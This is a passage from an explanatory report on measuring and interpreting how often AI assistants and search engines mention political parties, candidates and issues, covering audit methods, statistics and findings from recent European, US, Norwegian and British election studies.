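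The unsteered models had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, where a positive number means people moved towards the model's own position. Models told to present both sides made no detectable difference either. Telling a model to argue a side raised its influence by 10.6 points compared with leaving it unsteered.

The null result does not rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.17, where 1 means no influence. For a person who would otherwise be equally likely to support or oppose a politician or party, a ratio of 1.17 would raise the probability of support from 50% to about 54%, and a shift of that size would be enough to decide a close election. The interval does exclude a ratio of about 1.56, the smallest effect the study was designed to treat as meaningful.

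This is good evidence that a model's political lean, when it comes out only in ordinary conversation, changes few minds about familiar policies after a single chat. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of naming politicians, because the researchers supplied the proposals, asked people to support or oppose them, and did not vary which politicians the models mentioned. Most Americans also already have some opinion about guns and taxes. Most have none about an obscure candidate for a council seat, and Kam and Zechmeister found an effect of the name alone for that kind of candidate.

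### Separating the name from the praise

A direct test would vary whether an assistant names a candidate and whether it describes that candidate favourably, independently of each other. Pfister and colleagues come closest, with headlines. For an assistant, participants could ask who is standing in a local election and get an answer that names four candidates in neutral terms. The sentence about a fifth would come in four versions, assigned at random:

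| | Neutral description | Favourable description |
|---|---|---|
| **Not named** | "A surveyor is also standing." | "A widely respected surveyor is also standing." |
| **Named** | "Ruth Calder, a surveyor, is also standing." | "Ruth Calder, a widely respected surveyor, is also standing." |

Afterwards everyone would see a ballot paper with all five names and rate each candidate from 0 to 100. The difference in Calder's rating between the two neutral versions is the effect of being named, and the difference between the two versions that name her is the effect of praise. If the answer praises a surveyor without naming her, Calder's rating should hardly change, because nothing on the ballot paper connects her with the description. A change would suggest a flaw in the design, perhaps that the flattering adjective made the whole answer seem less trustworthy.

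The description should be dull. If it said that Calder would cut bus fares, naming her would also tell people whose policy it was, and those who wanted cheaper buses would have a reason to support her. The election should be fictitious, or at least one in which participants cannot vote, because the experiment might otherwise change a real result.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation σ of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a difference δ of 3 points. For a comparison of two equal groups, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group needs

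*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 2 × 625 × 7.85 / 9 ≈ 1,090

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With four versions, 1,090 people in each would take about 4,360 participants. Fewer would do if the researchers only wanted the average effect of naming across both kinds of description, because they could then pool the versions and compare two groups of 1,090.

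Testing whether a name and praise reinforce each other requires more participants. The researchers would have to compare one difference with another, which doubles the variance, so detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 2,180 people per version, or 8,720 in total. The Austrian results justify the larger sample, because if visibility works only by strengthening the effect of tone, an audit that counts names without recording tone would miss it.

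Experimenters often reduce the number of participants they need by asking for ratings beforehand and analysing the change. They can't do so here, because asking people to rate Ruth Calder would mention her to the groups that are not supposed to see her name.

A 3-point shift may also be optimistic. If the effect on votes were only as large as the average for lawn signs, Calder's support would rise from 20% to 21.7%, and a study would need almost 9,000 people in each of two groups to detect it. It might be better to start with unknown candidates and no party labels, where a larger effect is likely, and then add the labels to see whether any effect remains.

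The same experiment could test explanations for any effect it found. After rating the candidates, participants would estimate Calder's chance of winning and say which candidates they would consider voting for. These answers alone couldn't show why the mention had an effect, since someone who has come to like Calder may also overrate her chances. Before the ratings, the researchers would therefore show a random half of the participants a poll that put her on 15%. If naming her helped only those who had not seen the poll, people had probably been treating the mention as a sign that she could win.

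## How to measure visibility skew in an assistant's answers

To find out whether an assistant gives some parties disproportionate attention, a researcher sends it questions, counts the names in its answers and compares the counts with a benchmark. Researchers call this an *audit*. Each step involves choices that can change the result, sometimes by more than the skew itself. In a detailed example, *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited two assistants and four search engines around the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections.

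### Choosing the questions

The questions used in an audit should resemble the ones people ask. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million chatbot conversations that the users had agreed to release or had shared publicly. Politics came up in 3.9% of them. About 65% of the political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9% expressed an opinion or argued. Elections were the topic of just 4.8% of the political conversations in the largest collection, far behind legislation and government services. An audit limited to the question "Who should I vote for?" would therefore miss most of the occasions when an assistant might mention a party, such as when a user asks about a new law. These collections are not random samples of users, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

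People also phrase their questions more bluntly than researchers might. In *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the German media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, 2,009 chatbot users looked up political topics with a chatbot built into a survey. When they could pick the topic, 59% began with a one-sentence question and 27% with a few keywords, such as "Iran Krieg" (Iran war). Fewer than 1% used polite phrases or gave the chatbot a role to play.

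Small changes in wording can affect where the names in an answer come from. In the same study, the chatbot searched the web for 95% of first messages that contained a word like "current" or "today", but for only 60% of the others. A party founded last month may appear only if the assistant searches, so an audit should include questions with and without such words.

The auditor can then weight each type of query by how common it is. Suppose 70% of users type full questions and 30% type keywords, and Party D appears in 40% of the answers to full questions and 10% of the answers to keywords. The weighted figure is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, while a simple average would give 25%.

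A leading question can create the skew that the audit is supposed to detect. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), for example, used 882 questions that asked whether voters had found out that a German party held a position it had rejected. Such questions are a sensible way to test whether models will correct the mistake, but like the paired prompts about Obama and Reagan, they can't measure visibility.

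Damião and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions that named no party or politician, such as "What are the European Parliament parties?" But a question can steer the answer without naming anyone. They also asked who was going to win, which invites an answer about the front-runners, and a question about the dangers of immigration will tend to bring up parties that campaign against it. Auditors should therefore report results for each question as well as overall.

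Real conversations are another source of questions. Aldahoul and colleagues used a model to pick out 1,019 short political conversations between US users and a chatbot. The model also recorded any political names in them and whether the user wanted the assistant's own view. An auditor could use labels like these to keep only the opening questions that name nobody.

### Choosing the product

Most people use an assistant through an app or website, but researchers often use an *API*, which lets a program send text directly to the model. This is faster and cheaper, but the answers can differ. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine tests of ability and reliability, and their repeated answers agreed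 slightly more often. Neither adding standing instructions that had circulated publicly nor changing the API's settings reliably closed the gap.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between the API and ChatGPT in long conversations with simulated users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so an auditor can't correct API results by a fixed amount. The same API model's behaviour also completely reversed between tests two months apart.

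Neither study counted political names, but there are reasons to expect such counts to differ too. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, cites earlier findings that ChatGPT and the API differ in which sources they select and how varied those sources are. In the European part of Damião and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT refused some questions that the researchers typed by hand but none that they sent through the API. However, they ran the API questions in June 2025, a year after the election, which may explain some of the difference.

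An API may also lack a feature that the auditor assumes it has. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), an audit on behalf of the company Rankfor.AI, measured how often AI models name individual estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers. The first 600 requests to OpenAI went to a service that could not search the web with the chosen model, so Żatuchin had to repeat them all. Even after the correction, 23% of OpenAI's answers cited no source.

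An audit that makes claims about what voters see should test the product voters use. Wang and colleagues opened a fresh browser for each question, turned memory off, used the same subscription and network throughout, and submitted each question to all the systems within seconds. This setup shows what a new user would get. To study regular users, the Algorithms+Elections Project sent each question through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Differences between answers with the same setting show how much ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, and only a larger difference between the two settings counts as an effect of memory.

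Auditors should record the date, the model version and how they accessed the model, as Medienanstalt NRW recommends. They should also ask each question several times. Żatuchin sent every prompt to each model five times, while *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 50 conversations for each combination of assistant, topic and user identity, a limit set to keep the cost manageable.

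### Extracting and merging names

The next step is to make a table of which parties each answer mentions. It helps to start with a list of every party on the ballot, with its abbreviations, translations and best-known politicians, so that "CDU" and "Christian Democrats" count as the same German party. Names that are also ordinary words need extra care. For example, the name of Chega, a radical-right party in Portugal, means "enough", so a simple word search will count sentences that have nothing to do with the party.

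Researchers also have to decide whether mentioning a leader counts as mentioning the party. If an answer mentions the prime minister six times and her party once, the party could have one mention or seven. Damião and colleagues assigned politicians to their parties, which makes sense for comparing political families but credits a governing party with every reference to the head of government. Reporting separate counts for parties and politicians, along with their total, lets readers see how much the choice matters. Ambiguous names still need a rule. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht bore its founder's name, so "Wagenknecht" in an answer might refer to the politician or the party.

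The list also limits what the audit can find. For the European elections, Damião and colleagues kept only parties that already had seats in the European Parliament. This made the countries easier to compare, but it kept new parties out of the results, however often the assistants named them.

Many audits use an AI model to extract the names, and two rates describe its mistakes. *Precision* is the percentage of extracted mentions that are correct, and *recall* is the percentage of real mentions that the method finds. Żatuchin's main method, which used fixed rules, had 96.9% precision but only 61.7% recall. A second method, which matched names against a list, could not recognise any name that began with a letter outside the basic English alphabet, so a car salesperson whom the models named in 19 answers scored zero.

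Low recall distorts the comparison most when it varies between parties. Suppose an assistant mentions Parties A and D 100 times each, but the extraction finds 95 mentions of A and 60 of D. Party D then seems to have 39% of the two parties' mentions instead of 50%, and the audit reports a skew that doesn't exist.

The best protection is to have people read a random sample of answers and calculate both rates for each party and language. Damião and colleagues checked every extraction for the European elections, where many names were unfamiliar, and samples of 100 for the United States. Asking the same AI model to repeat the extraction is a poor substitute, because its repeated judgments of the same item are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains this with a statistical model. An AI model that misreads a sentence once may well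 misread it again.

Issues are harder to code than names. In Zu's check against human coding, the AI model's topic label, one of twelve, matched the human label for only 61% of the messages that both had classified as political. An audit of which issues an assistant raises therefore needs broader categories or more human checking than an audit of which parties it mentions.

### Four ways to count

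Once the names are in a table, there are at least four reasonable ways to measure a party's visibility. Let *N* be the total number of answers. For party *i*, *Aᵢ* is the number of answers that name it, *Mᵢ* is its total number of mentions, and *Fᵢ* is the number of answers that name it before any other party. The last measure weights each mention by 1/*r*, where *r* is its place among all party mentions in that answer, and *Wᵢ* is the sum of these weights for party *i*.

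| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance rate | *Aᵢ* / *N* | How often users see the party at all |
| Share of mentions | *Mᵢ* / Σ*Mⱼ* | How much of the naming goes to the party |
| First-mention rate | *Fᵢ* / *N* | How often the party comes first |
| Position-weighted share of mentions | *Wᵢ* / Σ*Wⱼ* | How much of the naming goes to the party if early mentions count more |

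These measures can disagree. Suppose an assistant gives four answers. The first two each name Party C, then Party B. The third names Party A five times, then Party B once, and the fourth names only Party B.

| Party | Appearance rate | Share of mentions | First-mention rate | Position-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| B | 100% | 36% | 25% | 34% |
| C | 50% | 18% | 50% | 31% |

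Party B has the highest appearance rate, Party A the largest share of mentions, and Party C the highest first-mention rate. The position-weighted shares are nearly equal. An auditor who reported only one measure could make any of the three parties look like the favourite, depending on which measure they chose.

Party A owes its large share of mentions to a single long answer. Calculating the shares within each answer and then averaging them can limit the influence of long answers. With this method, Party B's share rises to 54%, Party C has 25%, and Party A falls to 21%.

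Whether to use the appearance rate or the share of mentions depends on whether a party gains more from its first mention in an answer or from repeated mentions. First-mention rates and position weights are useful if many users stop reading early, but the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are only a guess at how fast users' attention fades. Testing other weights would show whether the results depend on that guess.

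A party's appearance rate depends on whether refusals are counted. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, refuses to name any party in 40 of them, and names Party D in 30 of the other 60. Party D's appearance rate is 30% if refusals count and 50% if they don't. Both figures are useful, but only the first describes how often a user who asks a question can expect to see Party D named. Damião and colleagues left refusals out when they counted mentions.

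Dropping refusals can also distort the share of mentions. If an assistant refuses most requests for voting advice but answers factual questions, the remaining answers mainly show how it handles factual questions. Other replies ask for clarification. In Żatuchin's audit, 140 of OpenAI's 600 replies asked which location the user meant, for instance which Dublin. An assistant asked about an election could similarly ask where the user lives. An audit should record refusals, requests for clarification and answers without names separately, and include them all in the total.

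### Comparing the counts with a benchmark

Suppose five parties received 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5% of the vote, and an audit finds that their shares of mentions are 25, 25, 30, 15 and 5%. Equal treatment would give each party 20%, so the visibility skews are as follows:

| Party | Vote share | Share of mentions | Gap against votes (points) | Gap against equal shares (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 25% | −10 | +5 |
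| B | 30% | 25% | −5 | +5 |
| C | 20% | 30% | +10 | +10 |
| D | 10% | 15% | +5 | −5 |
| E | 5% | 5% | 0 | −15 |

Party D gets more attention than its share of the vote but less than an equal share, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that the assistant favours Party D or that it neglects the party. Parties A and B get less than their share of the vote but more than an equal share. Only Party C gets too much attention by both benchmarks.

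*Total variation distance* sums up the whole pattern in one number. It is half the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*sᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

where *sᵢ* is a party's share of mentions and *bᵢ* its share under the benchmark. Against votes, the distance is (10 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 0) / 2 = 15 points. Against equal shares, it is (5 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 20 points. The result is the percentage of mentions that would have to move from one party to another for the shares to match the benchmark. Halving the sum avoids counting each move twice, once for the party that loses the mention and once for the party that gains it.

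The distance doesn't show which parties benefit, so it should appear alongside each party's gap. Gaps in percentage points can also understate the skew for small parties. Party C's share of mentions is 10 points above its vote share and Party D's is only 5 points above, but both parties' shares of mentions are 1.5 times their vote shares.

Grouping parties can change the result as well. If the auditor merges Parties D and E into one bloc, there are four groups, and an equal share is 25%. The groups' shares of mentions are 25, 25, 30 and 20%, so the distance from equality drops from 20 points to 5 although the answers are the same. The distance from the vote shares stays at 15, but only because neither D's nor E's share of mentions was below its vote share. This is a practical problem for studies that cover several countries. Damião and colleagues sorted European parties into five ideological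 groups. One of these, the mainstream right, combines conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats, so equal shares for the five groups don't mean equal shares for the parties.

The same team compared each group's mentions with equal shares, media coverage, polls and the previous election's results. Reporting several benchmarks lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice of benchmark.

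### Why 1,000 answers can be worth 64

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 20 questions 50 times each and collects 1,000 answers. If the assistant names the same two front-runners every time the auditor asks who will win, the fiftieth answer to that question adds little to the first. The 1,000 answers therefore contain less information than answers to 1,000 different questions would.

The *within-question correlation*, *ρ*, measures how alike the answers to the same question are. It is the proportion of the total variation that comes from differences between questions. If *ρ* is 0, answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and if it is 1, they are identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard formula from survey research for the resulting loss of precision, called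 the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of answers per question. With 50 answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 1,000 by 15.7 gives an *effective sample size* of about 64.

If Party D appears in half of the answers, 1,000 independent answers would give a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, but an effective sample of 64 gives a margin of about ±12 points.

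A correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt is realistic. Żatuchin measured 0.258 for whether an answer named an individual professional. With 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, that correlation reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407.

Repeating the same questions more often barely helps. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample can never exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however many times the auditor runs each question. Asking 200 questions five times each produces 1,000 answers with a design effect of only 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which gives an effective sample of about 455. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more questions rather than more repetitions.

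A small effective sample can also make a neutral assistant look skewed, because total variation distance can't be negative and random errors can only raise it above zero. Suppose an assistant's long-run shares of mentions exactly match the vote shares in the five-party example. The distance would still average about 9 points in a sample of 64 independent mentions, and about 2 points in a sample of 1,000. A reported distance of 15 points is therefore much weaker evidence of skew with 64 mentions than with 1,000.

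The correction applies when the auditor wants to draw conclusions about questions beyond those in the audit. If a regulator only wants to know how an assistant answers one particular question, 50 fresh answers to it are close to 50 independent observations. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, notes that whether to treat data as clustered depends on how the researcher sampled them.

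A simple way to handle the problem is to average the repeated answers to each question and analyse the 20 averages. Another is to use *clustered standard errors*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions. They allow for any degree of similarity within a group, but the usual formula tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum, and an audit with 20 questions has only 20.

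For sets of 3 to 29 questions, Damião and colleagues used a *sign-flip test*. They calculated each question's gap from the benchmark and averaged the gaps. Then they randomly flipped the signs of the gaps 9,999 times and checked how often the new average was at least as far from zero as the original. If that rarely happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the skew.

Such a test still needs enough questions. Damião and colleagues used only four for the assistants in each European country, which gives 16 possible combinations of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/16, or 12.5%, so a test that counted each question once could not reach the usual 5% threshold in a single country. The team also combined the results across countries, which adds power, but the countries got translations of the same four questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also treats translations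 of one question as a cluster.

Comparing assistants is easier. If every assistant gets the same questions, the auditor can compare their answers question by question, which largely cancels out the differences between questions. Applying the design effect for a single assistant's rate to this comparison would then overstate the uncertainty about which assistant names a party more often.

### Coding tone alongside mentions

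A table for an audit should have a row for each combination of answer and party, with separate columns for visibility, tone and endorsement. For one answer, part of it might look like this:

| Party | Mentions | Place in the answer | Tone (−1, 0 or +1) | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1st | −1 | No |
| C | 1 | 2nd | 0 | No |
| D | 0 | None | None | No |

Party D's tone is missing rather than 0, because an assistant that never mentions a party has not described it neutrally. If the coder entered 0, every omission would pull the party's average tone towards neutral.

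Keeping the columns separate prevents one kind of treatment from hiding another. Suppose Party A appears in 40 answers, 10 favourable, 10 neutral and 20 unfavourable, while Party D appears in 10 answers, 6 favourable and 4 neutral. Party A is four times as visible, but its average tone is (10 − 20) / 40 = −0.25, compared with +0.6 for Party D. Subtracting unfavourable answers from favourable ones would give Party A −10 and Party D +6, which doesn't show which party users see more often. A party with 100 neutral answers would score 0, the same as a party that never appears.

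Damião and colleagues did not code the tone of the mentions they counted, and they acknowledge that many may have been negative. They argue that visibility influences votes regardless of tone, but the Austrian newspaper studies cast doubt on that. The Algorithms+Elections Project recorded more, including which candidate ChatGPT named first and its tone toward each.

If an AI model codes the tone, its own political bias may affect the results. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) gave 16 models sentences that differed only in the name. Each sentence contained enough information to label it correctly regardless of the name, but the models still tended to rate left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones. A model with this tendency would overstate the criticism of right-wing parties in an assistant's answers.

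To check for this, an auditor can swap the party names in a sample of answers and see whether the coder's ratings change. The auditor can also replace the names with placeholders such as "Party X" before coding, although a reference to the chancellor or to a well-known policy may still reveal the party.

Differences in tone can also result from which questions users ask. If an assistant mentions Party E only when users ask about its most popular policy, the party may have a very favourable average tone and an appearance rate of 2%. Party A, which comes up in answers on many topics, from tax to hospital waiting lists, will attract more criticism. Comparing the two parties' tone only in answers to the same questions removes much of this difference, but it may leave very few answers about Party E.

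## What audits have found about whom assistants mention

Few audits have counted the names in assistants' answers to open political questions. The most detailed audit is by Damião and colleagues, who studied the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. In Europe, search engines named radical-right parties much more often than polls, past results or news coverage would predict. The findings on assistants are less clear and come from far less data.

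### How the 2024 audit worked

For the European election, the researchers ran 25 bots, automated web browsers that typed queries at a human pace and scrolled through the results. The bots connected from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, where polls differed greatly from country to country. Radical-right parties were ahead in Poland, for example, while in Ireland the radical left was almost level with the mainstream right. The bots sent Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo six short queries, such as "european elections choose party", in English and in the main local language.

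ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot received four full questions in the local language: what the European Parliament parties are, which European party is best, who would win and whom to vote for. Of the two, only Copilot could search the web.

The search data cover 1,455 first pages of results for the European election, compared with 128 answers from the two assistants together. The researchers also counted names only in headlines and web addresses for search engines, but in the whole answer for assistants. A headline has room for one or two names, whereas an answer can list every party in parliament, so a difference between Google and ChatGPT may partly come from how names were counted.

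The table shows how mentions were divided among five political groups in the European part of the audit, next to three benchmarks. The percentages are calculated from the gaps that Damião and colleagues published, and some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Political group | Seats won in 2019 | Seats predicted by polls | News coverage | Google (search) | ChatGPT (assistant) | Copilot (assistant) |
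|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 16% | 23% | 31% | 48% | 33% | 23% |
| Mainstream right | 39% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 29% | 28% |
| Greens | 12% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Mainstream left | 21% | 18% | 17% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Radical left | 12% | 10% | 6% | 12% | 4% | 3% |

The fourth benchmark, equal shares, would give each group 20%.

### The radical right in search results

Radical-right parties and politicians received almost half of Google's mentions. That is 32 percentage points more than their share of seats in 2019 and 17 points more than their share of news coverage. It is also 30 points more than their share in the polls according to the paper's main text, but 24.5 points more according to its appendix. Only 24.5 is consistent with the appendix's other figures.

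The radical right's share was higher on the other search engines, at 49% on Bing, 57% on DuckDuckGo and 63% on Yahoo. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take many of their results from Bing, so the four search engines' figures are not all independent. But the pattern appeared across most of the countries, including Ireland and Portugal, where radical-right parties were weak. The exceptions were Google's results in Germany and Austria.

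Most results led to general pages about the election, such as the European Union's own website, and named no party in the headline. On Bing, only 7% of the European results contained a political name, so these parties could have a large share of mentions and still appear in few results.

The statistical evidence for Google's excess is also weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The main test treats every search result as an independent observation, although five bots sending the same query from the same country will see nearly the same page. Damião and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, treating each query as one observation. Google's excess was still between 15 and 30 points, depending on whether the benchmark was news coverage, polls or past results, but it was no longer statistically significant against any of them. The excess on DuckDuckGo and Yahoo remained significant against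 all three.

The choice of benchmark matters a lot because news outlets in every country except Poland also gave the radical right more attention than its electoral strength would predict. These figures come from about 21,500 news items that the same team analysed in *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026). Being in government did not consistently predict visibility. Mainstream-right parties led the governments of both Austria and Portugal, but their visibility was 12 points lower in Austria.

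### What ChatGPT and Copilot mentioned

The radical right received 33% of ChatGPT's mentions. This is 17 percentage points above the group's share of seats in 2019 and 10 points above its polling figure, but only 2 points above its share of news coverage. Only the 17-point gap is statistically significant, even in the more lenient test, which treats all answers as independent. The radical right received 23% of Copilot's mentions, equal to its polling figure.

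Part of ChatGPT's excess could come from how the researchers grouped the parties. The European Parliament had seven political groups at the time. Damião and colleagues classed two as radical right and two as mainstream right, and gave each of the other three its own category. If an assistant answers "What are the European Parliament parties?" by listing each group once, the radical right gets 2/7 of the mentions, or 29%. That is 13 points above its 2019 share and 5 points above the polls, even though the answer treats all seven groups identically.

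Such a list fits ChatGPT's answers better than any of the four benchmarks does. Measured by total variation distance (the percentage of mentions that would have to be reassigned for the two to match), ChatGPT was 10 points from the list, 13 from news coverage, 21 from the polls, 22 from equal shares and 24 from the 2019 results. The list fits poorly for the radical left, which would get 14% of mentions under it but got 4% from ChatGPT.

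The Greens are the clearest case of over-representation by assistants. They received 19% of ChatGPT's mentions and 26% of Copilot's, compared with 8% in the polls and the 14% they would get from a list naming each of the seven groups once. In the more lenient test, Copilot's excess is statistically significant against news coverage, polls and past results, and ChatGPT's is significant against news coverage and polls. The search engines mentioned the Greens less than expected from any of these benchmarks.

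The models' own political leanings may not explain the Greens' share. When the University of Copenhagen gave chatbots the questions from a Danish candidate test, their answers did put them close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. But if assistants simply named the parties they agreed with, ChatGPT should have mentioned the radical left more often than the radical right, and instead it mentioned the radical right about eight times as often.

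### Issues in the US election

For the US election, bots sent queries to the search engines from 15 counties with different voting histories. Counting party names revealed little, because almost everything written about an American presidential election mentions both parties. Republicans received 51% of Google's party mentions, 3.6 points more than expected from state polls. The assistants rarely named a party or politician. When they did, ChatGPT split its mentions evenly between the parties, and 53% of Copilot's mentions were of Democrats.

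Damião and colleagues therefore also counted issues. They used two surveys from autumn 2024 to compare how often Republican and Democratic voters called each issue important, and sorted the issues into five categories by the difference. Immigration, for example, was much more important to Republicans, and health care was slightly more important to Democrats.

Google's results were much further from partisan balance than those of the other three search engines. Issues slightly more important to Republicans made up 83% of the issues in its results, 47 points more than their importance to voters in the surveys would predict. Most of that 83% was the economy, which accounted for 52% and matters to nearly everyone. Excluding the economy, 62% of the results still concerned issues that Republicans cared about more.

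The assistants' answers were also more balanced than Google's results. About 39% of ChatGPT's issue mentions went to issues that mattered more to Republicans and 39% to issues that mattered more to Democrats. For Copilot, the figures were 52% and 40%. But this balance hides large differences between the two assistants on individual issues:

| Issue | Share of ChatGPT's issue mentions | Share of Copilot's issue mentions |
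|---|---|---|
| Economy | 15% | 24% |
| Immigration | 10% | 17% |
| Health care | 13% | 16% |
| Climate and environment | 13% | 5% |
| Education | 11% | 0% |
| Violent crime | 0% | 7% |
| Abortion | 1% | 18% |

ChatGPT mentioned abortion once in 153 issue mentions, and Copilot about 20 times in 111. A voter who asked ChatGPT what the election was about would probably not have heard of an issue that made up almost a fifth of Copilot's answer. Both assistants could still look fair on a left–right scale, since ChatGPT brought up climate and racial inequality more often instead. If attention to abortion helps Democrats more than attention to climate does, the balance on paper would conceal an advantage. (ChatGPT may also have used phrases such as "reproductive health", which a coder could have filed under health care.)

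In their discussion, Damião and colleagues write that ChatGPT, like Google, emphasised Republican priorities, but the evidence for this is thin. ChatGPT mentioned immigration, the only issue that was much more important to Republicans, 16 times. It mentioned civil rights, the only issue in its answers that was much more important to Democrats, 8 times. In question-by-question tests, none of ChatGPT's differences from the surveys was statistically significant.

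### How much the assistant results can support

The search results are extensive enough to establish a pattern for the days before the European election, at least on some search engines. The assistant results are closer to a pilot study. All the European answers come from the same four questions, and ChatGPT named a relevant party in at most 47% of its answers in any country. When the question is the unit of analysis, the differences between ChatGPT's mentions and news coverage, polls or past election results are not statistically significant for any political group, including the Greens. The US answers also come from four questions, two of which are identical except that one begins "As an american".

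The paper is also inconsistent on some basic facts. It gives the number of assistant answers as 205 in one place and 174 in another. The main text says the European audit used GPT-4o, but the appendix lists the older ChatGPT-3.5. One table shows that ChatGPT refused 10% of the European questions that the researchers typed by hand, while another shows that it refused half of them in four of the five countries. In a sample this small, such discrepancies could noticeably change the percentages.

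Even without these problems, the results would describe products that have since changed. ChatGPT had no web access in the audit but can now search the web, which might bring its mentions closer to those in news coverage or search results. But Copilot had web access in 2024, and its mentions did not resemble those of Bing, which Microsoft also owns. In Europe, the radical right received 49% of mentions in Bing and 23% in Copilot. Part of that gap may exist because the audit counted names in headlines for Bing and in whole answers for Copilot.

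### Does visibility help a party that assistants criticise?

The audit didn't record tone, so many of a party's mentions could have come from warnings about extremism. Damião and colleagues reply that visibility influences how people vote regardless of tone. They add that many of the mentions appeared in news results or on reference pages such as Wikipedia, which readers tend to regard as neutral.

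The research cited for the reply doesn't quite support it. Two of the four studies concern the salience of issues, not parties. A third is the Danish study of television news, in which visibility and favourable tone each helped a party. Visibility mattered among parties covered in a similar tone, but that doesn't mean a party gains from frequent attacks. If 100 more mentions add one point of support and a hostile tone takes away two, the party loses a point overall.

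Other experiments and campaigns support the reply less. In the Rifaa experiments, dominating the headlines no longer helped a politician when the headlines were negative. In the Austrian newspaper studies, visibility had no clear effect of its own but changed the effect of tone. If frequent mentions make criticism more damaging, a radical-right party with 48% of mentions could be worse off than one with 20%.

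Radical-right parties might be an exception. Some of their supporters distrust established media and may treat criticism as a recommendation, and a new party can gain from any mention that tells sympathetic voters it exists. The published counts are not enough to settle this, but the assistant part of the audit has at most 205 answers, and two people could code their tone in a day or two.

The point about Wikipedia and news results is stronger, since a link to a party's encyclopedia entry is hardly an attack. But it applies only to search engines, because the names in ChatGPT's and Copilot's answers appeared in sentences the assistants wrote themselves.

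### More even attention in Norway

More recently, Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared how much attention AI chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to issues, candidates and parties during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When he asked the chatbots conventional questions, they emphasised much the same issues and candidates as the other two sources.

Parties were the main exception. News sites concentrated on the large parties, while the chatbots gave roughly similar attention to all the major ones. If nine parties get equal attention, each gets about 11% of the mentions. That is more than twice the vote share of a party with 5% of the vote, and less than half that of a party with 28%. The chatbots were therefore less skewed than the news sites when compared with equal shares, but they favoured small parties when compared with vote shares.

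ChatGPT's 2024 answers partly fit this pattern. The mainstream right, by far the largest group, received 12 points less than the polls would predict, and the much smaller Greens received 11 points more. The radical left does not fit, because it polled slightly higher than the Greens but was hardly mentioned. Norway's result also concerns individual parties in one country, whereas the European audit compared broad groups in five.

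When the question included personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots' answers shifted toward issues and parties that matched those details. For example, a user who mentions working on a farm might hear more about agricultural policy and the party most associated with it. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together start a spiral in which people see more and more of what suits their side.

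He doesn't think this had happened on any scale in 2025. A small voter survey accompanying the study suggested that few people used chatbots for the election and that most who did asked conventional questions. The German regulator's finding that people mostly type a single sentence or a few keywords is consistent with this. But the result shows why an audit with anonymous questions, such as the one from 2024, can't describe what an assistant tells users who talk about themselves.

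An MIT study of 16 million election-related answers also found that chatbots were sensitive to steering, according to Fortune (2025). Sarah Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that developers avoid personalised replies to political questions. An assistant could begin with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues. In Norway, that would presumably have meant starting with the more even list of parties.

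### Two British studies by companies

Companies now pay other firms to measure how often they appear in AI answers, and some of these firms have applied their tools to politics. In May 2026, one of them, Peec AI, published a study of British politics based on 5,000 prompts and more than 280,000 data points. It reported that Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, appeared in 88% of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, and that Labour's Keir Starmer appeared in 11% of ChatGPT's responses.

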